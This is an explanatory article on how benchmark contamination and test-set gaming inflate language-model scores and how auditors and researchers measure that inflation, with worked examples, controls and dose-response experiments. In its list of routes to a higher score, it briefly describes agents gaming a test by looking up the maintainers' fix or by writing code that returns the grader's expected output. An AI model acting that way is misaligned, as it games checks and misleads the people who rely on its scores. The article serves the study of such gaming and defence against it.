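# How to measure benchmark contamination and the gaming of test sets

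## What contamination and gaming are, and how they raise a score

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models. It has a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, and a grader, which is a program, model or person that decides whether each answer is correct. Developers run a model on the items and publish its score, usually the percentage it got right, as evidence of what the model can do. The score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability. Contamination means that test items, their answers or close equivalents have reached the model before or during the test. Gaming means raising the score by methods that do not improve the ability the test is meant to measure. The two can overlap, for example when a developer deliberately trains a model on the test.

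Items and graders vary between benchmarks. GSM8K consists of short grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a program grades them by comparing the model's final number with the right one. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with four options each. Chatbot Arena has no answer key. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor grades them by voting for the better reply. SWE-bench tests programming. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, each item starts from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes two sets of automatic tests, which the model can't see. One set fails until the bug is fixed, and the other checks that the change has broken nothing else.

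When each item has one right answer, the score is the model's accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly. For tasks like those in SWE-bench, the score is usually called a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model's work passes the tests. Models give different answers on different runs, so careful evaluators try each task several times and average the results to get "pass@1", the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gaps between scores are measured in percentage points, and a gap that looks like progress can come from only a few items. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-item selection from SWE-bench, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). That rise equals 30 items, so a leak that supplied 30 answers the model could not have worked out would raise the score by the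 same amount.

All of this assumes that the model was not trained on the test. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the method as "one simple trick": split the data into a training set and a test set, let people do anything they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. A test set kept out of training is called a held-out test. Its items represent all the similar items the model has never seen, so a score on a few hundred of them is evidence about the rest. Keeping the two sets separate was easy when one researcher had both on one disk. It is harder now because language models are trained on a large part of the public web, which also contains many test sets.

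Benchmark scores can have large consequences. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to one benchmark result, a neural network's win on the image-recognition test ImageNet in 2012. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies now use coding scores to promote new models, and their customers use them to choose tools. OpenAI also uses benchmark results to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

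OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to replace older versions of SWE-bench. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

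### Where a model meets the test

A language model is trained in stages, and test material can enter at any of them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. That text includes benchmark files and forum threads that discuss the answers. SWE-bench is an extreme case, because its bug reports and their fixes were public before they became a test.

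In fine-tuning, the next stage, developers train the model on a smaller collection of requests with good answers, and a paraphrased test question looks like any other item in that collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This requires tasks with checkable answers, and a benchmark is a ready-made set of them. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training.

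The last stage is the test itself. Many tests now run the model as an agent with a file system, a command line and sometimes the web, so it may be able to find the answers. A model that only reads a question and writes an answer has little to work with beyond the question. In the podcast episode *What I learned from cheating clankers*, Wilson (2026) describes a series of recent cases in which agents gamed the testing system.

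For most models, nobody outside the company can check how common leakage is at each stage of training, because the developers keep the training data private. Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers publish everything. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a 1% sample of its pre-training text and all of its post-training data. Every data set contained equivalents of items from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises. The reinforcement learning data also contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word. The Olmo team had been reporting scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

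### Six routes to a higher score

- The test item is in the training data verbatim. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one GSM8K question and then went on to write out the next questions in the test set, in order, with their worked solutions.
- The training data contain a paraphrase or an equivalent. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list; Olmo 3's training text includes a function that does the same job by a different method, with hardly any wording in common.
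- The developer trains on similar tasks. Knowing that a benchmark uses four-option questions, a team mixes a great many four-option questions into its training data.
- The model finds the answer during the test. An agent with web access has to repair a bug from a public project, and looks up the repair that the project's maintainers made.
- The model exploits the grader. The automatic test tries a function on a single input, so the model writes a function that always returns the output expected for that input.
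- The developer submits many variants and publishes the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tried out on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, under a policy that let a few companies keep back the scores they did not like.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, is the source of the ERNIE example and also defines two terms that were already in use. "Benchleaking" means that a benchmark's own test examples enter the training data, so the score reflects recall. "Benchmaxxing" means optimising towards a benchmark without training on its test examples, by writing similar examples, tuning the model to the answer format, or guessing what the grader rewards. The terms are useful, but benchleaking leaves out answers that a model finds during the test, which also count as contamination,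 and benchmaxxing leaves out the selective publishing of scores, which is a form of gaming. A paraphrased test item doesn't fit clearly under either term, because the test's content has entered training but its text has not.

Paraphrases matter because the usual defence, searching the training data for strings that also occur in the test, can miss them. Spiesberger and colleagues tested published filters of this kind, and some others, on the equivalents they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

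Unlike the other practices, publishing the best of many variants can raise a score without anyone seeing a test item. Every score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, and the highest of 27 scores probably benefited from more luck than most. Scores can also leak information, because a developer who keeps whatever change raised the score gradually learns about the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries to the same held-out set among the ways test information reaches a model.

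Training on similar tasks is the contested item on the list. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) say that it "is not a malpractice" and treat it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. Some developers include question-and-answer data in pre-training, and others choose their mix of training text by checking which mix gives the best benchmark scores. The effect is large. Across 56 models, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K for the same amount of pre-training computation. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data for each task, the gap nearly disappeared, so the newer models' lead came mostly from training on similar tasks. Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the score is used for. A buyer who needs arithmetic does get a model that answers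 more arithmetic questions correctly, but a researcher would be wrong to take the lead as a sign of a better way to build models.

### Accident and strategy

Deliberate gaming and accidental contamination can raise a score by the same amount. The developers of Soofi S, a German–English model, contaminated it by accident. They wanted a training set of paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, has no training portion, and its publishers released the whole test under the default label "train". The developers' software selected data by label, so it included the test. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the developers learned of this only when outsiders examined the published data.

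They had been watching the scores throughout, and nothing in the curve for GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, looked wrong. Soofi S rose from 32.3% to 43.4% on it over a late phase of training, with no jump where the paraphrases came in. That 11.1-point gain was smaller than the 18.3-point gain over the same period on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

If a second team had deliberately trained its model on the same paraphrases, with the same data and training otherwise, it would have produced the same model and the same 43.4%. No measurement of the model could distinguish the honest team from the dishonest one. Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the code that assembled the data, internal messages, or what the developer disclosed and when. Proof that a developer cheated also doesn't establish how much the cheating raised the score, which may be very little.

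The size of the inflation is unknown even for Soofi S, where the cause is public, because some of those 11.1 points may be real improvement. To separate the two, someone would have to train the same model without the paraphrases and compare the scores.

Picking the best variant also inflates a score whether or not the team means to game the test. Singh and colleagues write of "willful engagement" by a handful of companies. But a team that builds 27 versions just to make a good model, then reports the winner's score from the same comparison used to pick it, gets the same upward bias as a team looking for a lucky score.

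### Recalling an answer and learning a skill

Here is an invented item. "Rolls come in bags of 6. Nadia buys 7 bags and gives away 15 rolls. How many rolls does she have left?" The answer is 42 − 15 = 27.

Suppose three models all answer the question correctly. The first memorized the question and its answer, 27, in training. The second has seen many questions of this type and learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third. The third works out what the question describes. Their answers to the original question don't distinguish them. If we change the number of bags she buys, the first model gets the question wrong, but the other two still get it right. If she also gives away bags instead of rolls, each model gives a different answer.

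| Version of the item | Right answer | Stored answer | Recipe | Working it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 bags, gives away 15 rolls | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 9 bags, gives away 15 rolls | 39 | 27 | 39 | 39 |
| 7 bags, gives away 2 bags | 30 | 27 | 40 | 30 |

Real models can mix these cases. One may partly remember an answer and partly compute it, and a leaked item with a worked solution can teach some arithmetic as well as the answer. The recipe column is especially relevant because experiments have found something similar. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of half the items in a benchmark. Its score usually also rose on the other half, which it had not trained on, but mostly did not rise on related benchmarks, a pattern they call shallow generalization. The evidence from related benchmarks is somewhat weak, since the model scored near chance on one of them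 and another tested science knowledge where the original tested logic. Still, the result means that a right answer to an unseen item does not rule out contamination.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, on which newer models did no better than older models of comparable size and training. In the standard version of these tests, the grader checks which possible answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's format, which lists all the options and has the model choose one, the newer models scored well above the older ones. Because the questions required the same knowledge in both formats, the researchers inferred that the newer models had learned how to do multiple choice.

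## Defining the inflation and choosing a design

Nobody trained Soofi S without the paraphrases, so one of the two scores needed to calculate its inflation is missing. Every measurement of inflation has the same problem:

*inflation = observed score − score of the same model without the contamination or gaming*

The score a model would have earned without exposure to the test items is a counterfactual, and estimating it is a causal problem. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) treats the problem much like a drug trial, where exposure is the treatment, accuracy is the outcome, and the goal is to estimate the effect of one on the other. Finding a test item in the training data shows only that the model was exposed to it, not how much the exposure changed its accuracy.

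Singh then built an experiment that measures both scores. It has 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to which is right, so a model that hasn't seen the answers can only guess. Singh trained two copies of a model, gave each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies task by task. Without the answers, the copies got about 25% right. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language, although the amount of exposure was the same in every case. Singh also used different sampling settings in different cases, which may explain some of the spread. Even so, subtracting one standard correction from every contaminated score would be a mistake.

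The definition must also specify what the hypothetical clean model was not trained on, which could be only the exact test items, their paraphrases as well, or all practice on similar tasks too. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) ties this choice to the comparison benchmark. Comparing a benchmark with a reworded version of itself measures gains that depend on the wording. Using new items of the same kind also captures gains that depend on the particular questions, and using another benchmark for the same skill, such as MathQA for GSM8K, captures gains that depend on the benchmark as a whole. *ConStat* calls any such gain contamination, whatever caused it. This definition makes cheating harder to hide, but it also covers models that were never trained on a test item. Using "contamination" for the leak and "inflation" for its effect avoids that confusion.

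### Four findings that people confuse

- Exposure: whether any test item was in the training data.
- Exposed fraction: what share of the items was there.
- Inflation: how many points the score rose as a result.
- Ranking: whether the models would stand in a different order without it.

A large exposed fraction does not imply a large inflation. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and measured how much better models did on the public questions than on the new ones. They compared the results with an earlier study of how often three models could restore a hidden answer option from TruthfulQA word for word. GPT-3.5 restored 10% and had 13.1 points of inflation, GPT-4 restored 12% and had 11.1, and Mistral 7B restored 15% and had 8.5. Three models are too few to establish that inflation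 falls as recall rises, but they show that a recall rate is a poor substitute for measuring inflation.

Exposure can even leave the score almost unchanged. *The Contamination Paradox* starts from two sets of results that seem to conflict. Scores rise with the number of copies of a test in the training data, yet Bordt and colleagues (2025) found little or no effect in "overtrained" models, which are trained on far more text than their size requires. Frontier developers usually build models of this kind.

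The exposed fraction is hard to infer from a model's behaviour. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) treats the responses to a benchmark as a mixture. If a fraction α of the items was in the training data, a share α of the responses follows the pattern for seen items and the rest follows the pattern for clean ones. When the two patterns are identical, no number of test items will reveal α. A result of "no evidence of contamination" can therefore come from a clean benchmark or from a weak test. The calculation assumes that training on some items does not affect responses to the others, but Spiesberger and colleagues found such spillover in Olmo 3.

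Inflation is an average over items, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that try to undo contamination by steering a model away from memorized answers. Researchers usually judge such a method by whether the average score returns to that of a clean model. But if the model's chance of a right answer stays 20 points too high on half the questions and falls 20 points too low on the other half, the average gap is zero even though the method has restored none of the questions. Hou and colleagues instead sample many answers to each question and compare the treated model with the clean one question by question.

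Inflation changes the ranking of two models only when it differs between them by more than the gap in their scores. If model A scores 80% with 5 points of inflation and model B scores 78% with 1 point, the clean scores are 75% and 77%, and B should be ahead. If both have 5 points of inflation, the order is right, but both scores are 5 points too high.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events from an online prediction market. The large commercial models had mostly finished training later than the small ones, so they could have read about more of the outcomes. On 94 questions settled after every model's training had ended, the large models' lead shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%, and the ranking of individual models was only moderately stable. Some of that shrinkage may have occurred because the newer questions were harder for everyone. Xiao and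 Cheng (2026) reanalysed results for 47 public models on four standard benchmarks and concluded that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards.

### What a gap is made of

Since the clean score is missing, an auditor compares the benchmark with something else, such as reworded items. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, split the resulting difference into two parts:

*observed gap = exposure effect + ordinary gap*

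The ordinary gap is the difference in scores that would appear even without exposure to the test set, because the comparison items are harder, less natural or in a different format.

Suppose a model scores 81% on the original items and 74% on reworded ones. The auditor then writes private items in the style of the benchmark and rewords them by the same rules. The model can't have seen either version, but it scores 3 points lower on the reworded ones. Rewording alone therefore seems to account for 3 points of the original 7-point gap, which leaves 4 for exposure.

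That subtraction assumes that rewording lowers scores by the same amount on the benchmark as on the private items. If the two drops could differ by up to 2 points either way, the exposure effect lies between 2 and 6 points. Chance adds to the uncertainty. If each gap has an error margin of 3 points, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points, so the true effect could be zero. Opoku and Banahene combine both kinds of uncertainty in what they call a sensitivity interval.

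Ordinary gaps can be large. Opoku and Banahene cite Xiao and Cheng's finding that clean models lost about 21 points on HellaSwag from paraphrasing alone. In Opoku and Banahene's own audit of five open models, the ordinary gap also depended on the scoring method. On 40 private science questions, SmolLM2-1.7B did 8.8 points worse on the original questions than on the rewordings when they scored it by the probability of each option, but 8.8 points better when they scored the letter it wrote. An auditor therefore has to measure the ordinary gap on the same model with the same scoring method, rather than take it from another paper.

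The ordinary gap can also hide inflation. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 72% on a benchmark and 60% on a reference test, a gap of 12 points. But the benchmark is much harder than the reference test, so other models that score 60% on the reference test would get about 37% on the benchmark. The ordinary gap is therefore −23 points, and the estimated inflation is 12 − (−23) = 35 points.

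If a leak also raises accuracy on the comparison items, that part of the gain cancels out. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 GSM8K items each. Relative to held-out items, accuracy rose 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on unseen rewordings. An auditor comparing the two versions would find a gap of only 6 points. The "exposure effect" in the formula is the part of the gain that does not carry over to the comparison items.

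### Negative and positive controls

The private items in the example are a negative control. They go through the whole procedure but cannot be contaminated, so any gap they produce must have another cause. Models that predate the benchmark can also serve as a control. Haimes and colleagues gave their new questions to three models from before TruthfulQA's release, and the scores on the old and new questions differed by only 1.2 to 3.3 points. However, the error margins were as high as 8 points, and such old models are too weak to be of much use as a control for difficult items. When the experiment involves training, the control is a training run without the leak. Opoku and Banahene ran this control for ARC and found apparent effects of 2 points or less, compared with 24 to 51 points with the leak.

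A positive control is a model known to be contaminated. If a design detects no contamination in that model, its negative results on other models are weak evidence. In their first attempt at a positive control on ARC, Opoku and Banahene trained a model on 100 questions in a format that ended with the letter of the correct option, but their scoring method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, even though the training curve looked normal. They had required a gain of at least 5 points relative to untouched questions, so they recorded a failed control and drew no conclusion about the audit.

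They then replaced the letter with the text of the correct option, and the relative gain was 49 points. The gap between original and reworded questions was still −2. The rewordings kept the answer options word for word, so a model that had memorized the right option could recognize it in either version. Without the positive control, they could easily have mistaken the −2 gap for evidence of a clean model.

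### What to fix in advance

An auditor who has seen the results can drop a few awkward items, try another prompt or relax the standard of proof until a finding appears or disappears. Registration prevents this, or at least exposes it. Before running any model, the auditor files a dated plan that sets the items, prompts, scoring, reasons for excluding an item, number of models and claim rule, which is the result that would justify saying "inflated". Opoku and Banahene's rule required the observed gap to be distinguishable from zero both before and after correcting for the ordinary gap. This rule is strict and would miss most ten-point advantages.

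Even with a plan, a study can go wrong. Opoku and Banahene set a length limit that cut off 40.7% of one model's answers on the GSM8K items. They logged an amendment, reran the test with a higher limit and published both results. The score of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 71% to 93%, while its gap stayed within a point of zero. The researchers also ran a corrected version of the failed ARC control, although their plan for that control ruled out any further ARC studies. They disclose this and invite sceptical readers to discount the corrected version.

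The number of models matters because every test is another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Opoku and Banahene ran a detector based on the model's confidence on ten combinations of model and benchmark, and it flagged one, with a p-value of 0.017. A standard correction for ten tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which removes the flag. They report that their plan had not specified a correction.

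### Matching the design to the access

What an auditor can find out depends largely on what the developer has made available.

| Question | Access | Design | Main assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was any item exposed, and what fraction? | Training data | Search for copies and equivalents of each item | The search recognizes equivalents | Paraphrases it misses; unpublished stages of training |
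| How far did the score rise? | Training data and weights | Train matched copies with and without the items | A leak affects the copies as it affected the real model | A different dose or stage; spillover onto unexposed items |
| Was any item exposed? | Weights | Compare internal activity on test items and on unseen text | The two sets differ only in exposure | Differences in topic, style or difficulty |
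| Was any item exposed? | Token probabilities | Compare the probability of test items with that of matched unseen text | The two sets differ only in exposure | Differences in date or vocabulary |
| Was the benchmark file in training? | Token probabilities | Compare the published order of the items with shuffled orders | A clean model has no preference for the published order | Training data with the items in another order |
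| How far did the score rise? | Answers only | Compare original items with new or reworded ones, corrected by controls or reference models | The correction matches the benchmark's ordinary gap | A leak that helps on both sets; a poorly matched control |
| Did rankings change? | Answers only | Rank the models again on items newer than all of them | Old and new items test the same skill | Wrong training dates; too few items |
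| Was the benchmark file in training? | Control before release | Plant random markers in the items | Only a model trained on the file can know the markers | A developer who removes them |
| How far did the score rise? | Control before release | Keep back a random part of the items | The private part stays private | A leak; spillover from the public part |

Having a model's token probabilities as well as its answers does not always give a better result. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods that use token probabilities to recognize training text, and the best reached an average AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the two groups of texts were badly matched, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), three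 methods for testing whole data sets gave the right answer in 201 of 335 trials.

Differences in item difficulty can also bias estimates based on a model's weights. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes estimating inflation by subtracting accuracy on the quarter of items with the weakest signs of memorization inside the model from accuracy on the quarter with the strongest. Easy items tend to be short and common online, so they may show stronger signs of memorization and also get more right answers, even without inflation. The proposed remedy is to match the two groups for difficulty, using the scores of models that are older than the benchmark or have verified clean training data.

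### Two cases

For a model that outsiders can reach only through its API, the best choice is to write new items that match the benchmark and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Reworded items take less work to write, but the GSM8K experiment suggests that a leak could raise scores on them too, so most of its effect would cancel out. Models older than the benchmark, or a panel of reference models like the 20 that Dekoninck and colleagues used, can show how much the two sets differ in difficulty. The estimate of inflation will probably be too low, because training on leaked items can also help with new items of the same kind. It can support a statement such as "this model scores 6 points higher on the public items than their difficulty explains", but not an accusation that the developer trained on the test.

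An open model with published training data allows a direct answer, but such models are rare. Shi and colleagues found only two families, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, with complete data for pre-training, post-training and "mid-training", the stage between them that uses selected high-quality text. The auditor should search the data first. This search gives a lower limit on the exposed fraction, because even a good search misses some equivalent items. The automated judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed 30.4% of one type of match for CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

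The auditor should then take a version of the model saved before the leak and continue training two copies, one with the exposed items and one with unrelated text in their place. Repeating this with several random seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance. The average difference in score between the copies estimates the inflation without any comparison items. A leak in pre-training is harder to measure because few outsiders can afford to repeat that stage. They would have to use a smaller model or a shorter run, and either change can alter the effect of a leak.

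## Training models on test items on purpose

Researchers can also measure contamination without a suspect model by putting test items into the training data themselves, which is called planted contamination. They use the same paired training runs that can reconstruct a past leak. They know which items were in each model's training data and how often, and they get the clean score from a real model trained alongside. The dose is the number of times an item appears in a model's training. Testing several doses gives a dose-response curve, which shows how many points a leak of a given size adds.

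### Building the experiment

Experiments that leak test items on purpose need items that the model hasn't already seen, because otherwise they measure only the effect of extra copies. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models that differ only in some inserted text, including test items, after removing 7,540 training documents that matched it. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) instead had a language model invent events, write news articles and blog posts about them, and write questions about the articles. The multiple-choice tests used only questions that the model could not answer without the article. No earlier training text can contain those answers, but the results don't directly show how a leak affects a real benchmark.

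The next step is to choose the leaked items at random. If they were the ones people quote most online, they might also be easier, and the comparison would mix the effect of leaking with the effect of easier items. The Hubble researchers also chose at random whether each item appeared in the training text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items that appeared zero times serve as the comparison group, provided the model really wasn't exposed to them. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found near-duplicate questions in all the common benchmarks they used, so a leaked question could give away the answer to a held-out one. They removed thousands of questions and then tested for remaining leaks. A model that scored over 97% on leaked questions scored 42.2% on held-out ones, about the same as a clean model (41.9%).

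Both models need the same amount of training, so the leaked items should replace other text, not add to it. At high doses, they replace much of that text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, put up to 3,162 copies of one test into a fixed training budget. Based on their figures for the size of the test and the budget, 3,162 copies made up nearly two thirds of the largest model's training text.

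Each dose also needs several runs with different random seeds, which few researchers can afford. Schaeffer and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and dose, and the Hubble researchers did the same for their main comparison.

Bordt and colleagues and the Hubble researchers both leaked different items at different doses within a single run. This design takes less compute and allows larger models, but any spillover from the leaked items also raises the score on the zero-dose items. To detect it, the researcher has to compare scores on those unexposed items between the leaked model and a clean one. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for every dose, which gives tighter control. But they leaked the whole test each time, so they had no unexposed test items left and had to modify the old ones.

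The grader needs checking as well. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the benchmark's own reference solutions through a widely used scoring program, and it marked about 30% of them as incorrect. They got the program fixed before relying on it.

### How the score rises with the dose

Bordt and colleagues mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text of four models. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or number that training adjusts. This ratio is often called the Chinchilla amount, after the model that made it a standard. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

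| Parameters | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Training on four copies of the test items raises the smallest model's score by about 6 points and the largest model's by almost 16. Twelve copies are enough for the smallest model to outscore a clean model 13 times its size.

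On multiple-choice questions, even a faint memory of an item can help a model pick the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models that had to write the whole answer. They pre-trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on text that included varying numbers of copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly more problems than models trained without the set. With around 100 copies, the score jumped. For the largest model, 100 copies is about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would likely add.

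A single copy did have an effect on a more sensitive measure, the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the reference solutions token by token. For each number of copies *R*, the researchers fitted a curve relating loss to the computation *C* spent on pre-training:

*loss = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))*

As *C* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The estimate of *E* is 3.594 for clean training text and 0.0347 for text with 316 copies of the test. Almost all the models trained on at least one copy had a loss below 3.594, which, taken literally, means that adding one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited computation on clean text would.

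There are three reasons not to take it literally. The clean curve has three adjustable parameters and is based on only five small models. A loss of 3.594 is equivalent to choosing among about 36 equally likely tokens at every step, and much larger models surely predict mathematics better than that. Finally, one copy lowered the loss but hardly increased the number of problems solved. The result does show that a leak can lower the loss long before it changes the score.

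### What the MATH models had learned

Schaeffer and colleagues then showed that the contaminated models had memorized strings of text. They tested the models on two modified versions of MATH, one that changed only the wording and one that changed only the numbers. At every model size and reported dose, up to 316 copies, the models solved at most 0.04% of either version, the same as clean models.

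Such small models can't do competition mathematics at all, though, so the leaked solutions had no existing skill to improve. A larger model might learn more from the same text. When Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned models on leaked GSM8K items, most of the gain carried over to reworded versions.

The memorized solutions were also sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A single random departure from a long memorized solution can stop the model from reproducing the rest.

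The researchers then fine-tuned the contaminated models on MATH's official training problems. Loss on the test fell for models with fewer than 10 copies of the test, stayed the same at 10 copies, and rose above that. On problems with changed numbers, however, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were learning some mathematics while forgetting memorized solutions, and in the heavily contaminated models the forgetting had the larger effect on test loss. A developer who sees test results get worse after legitimate training might therefore suspect a leak.

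### Forgetting

Further pre-training, like fine-tuning, can overwrite a leak. Bordt and colleagues were the first of these groups to measure this closely. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text and leaked the questions only between the first and second multiples of that amount. After one more multiple of clean text, the model still scored higher on leaked questions, however many times it had seen them. After five, no difference remained, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

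When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of training on new text, the forgetting levelled off and some of the advantage remained.

They repeated the test on a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, by adding four copies of four benchmarks to its training data. Scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, though about 2 points were left on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. OLMo-7B had 5.9 times as many parameters as a smaller model the researchers tested, and it needed 5.9 times as much text to forget the benchmarks.

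Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. Each later step multiplies an early step's contribution by (1 − γλ), where γ is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. The product of these factors gives the fraction left at the end of training. Bordt and colleagues found that their small models forgot faster than this calculation predicts, so they used it as a cautious estimate for models too expensive to retrain. It suggests that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, only the first 10%.

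Later experiments mostly agree. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fresh text also dilutes a leak of written solutions. In the Hubble models, which have one or eight billion parameters, Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies of a test item had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training text than in 100 billion. Even with 100 billion tokens, though, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. When they inserted the text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized it, and when they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread the same text throughout.

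The two groups differ on that last point. Bordt and colleagues saw the strongest effect for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training, not for those whose copies came late. This may be because they compared questions within one run, where copies happened to fall early or late, rather than separate runs with all the copies at one end. Both results imply that the timing of a leak matters about as much as its size. A forum thread included in the first week of pre-training may have no effect, while the same thread in the fine-tuning data is followed by little training that could remove its effect.

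### Equivalent items in the Olmo 3 data

All these experiments used exact copies of test items, but real training data also contains many examples that are equivalent to a test item without copying it. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training example as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. In the Olmo 3 data, they found at least one such example for every MBPP problem and for 76% of CodeForces problems. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to a given MBPP problem.

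The fine-tuning experiments, in which Olmo 3 trained on half of a benchmark, gave the clearest results on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Olmo 3 solved 66.0% of them before fine-tuning. Training on exact copies of one half raised its accuracy to 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the unseen half. Training on rewritten puzzles with the same underlying logic had a similar effect, raising accuracy to 87.5% on the half that was rewritten and 87.9% on the unseen half, a gain of 22 points on unseen items. Training on texts that were similar but not equivalent to MuSR items changed its accuracy by no more than 3 points.

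Part of the 22 points may have come from the reasoning that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote for the training examples. The starting score belongs to a model with no extra training, so the 22 points include any benefit from that reasoning. The gains grew when the researchers used a better teacher model.

Results on the other benchmarks were less clear. Training on exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, while rewritten puzzles barely helped and one kind lowered accuracy. On MBPP, exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on seen items and 2.4 on unseen ones, while rewritten items raised them by 8.7 and 7.2. Olmo 3 had already been trained on many items from both benchmarks, or equivalents of them, so neither experiment started with an uncontaminated model.

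A second experiment added the missing comparison and adjusted the amount of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of three base models. One copy was trained on 10,000 ordinary examples, and the other on the same set with 500 examples replaced by equivalents of 125 MuSR puzzles. That is four equivalents per puzzle, which matches the rate they had estimated for MBPP. The table shows the contaminated copy's lead, in points, after ten passes through the data.

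| Model | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

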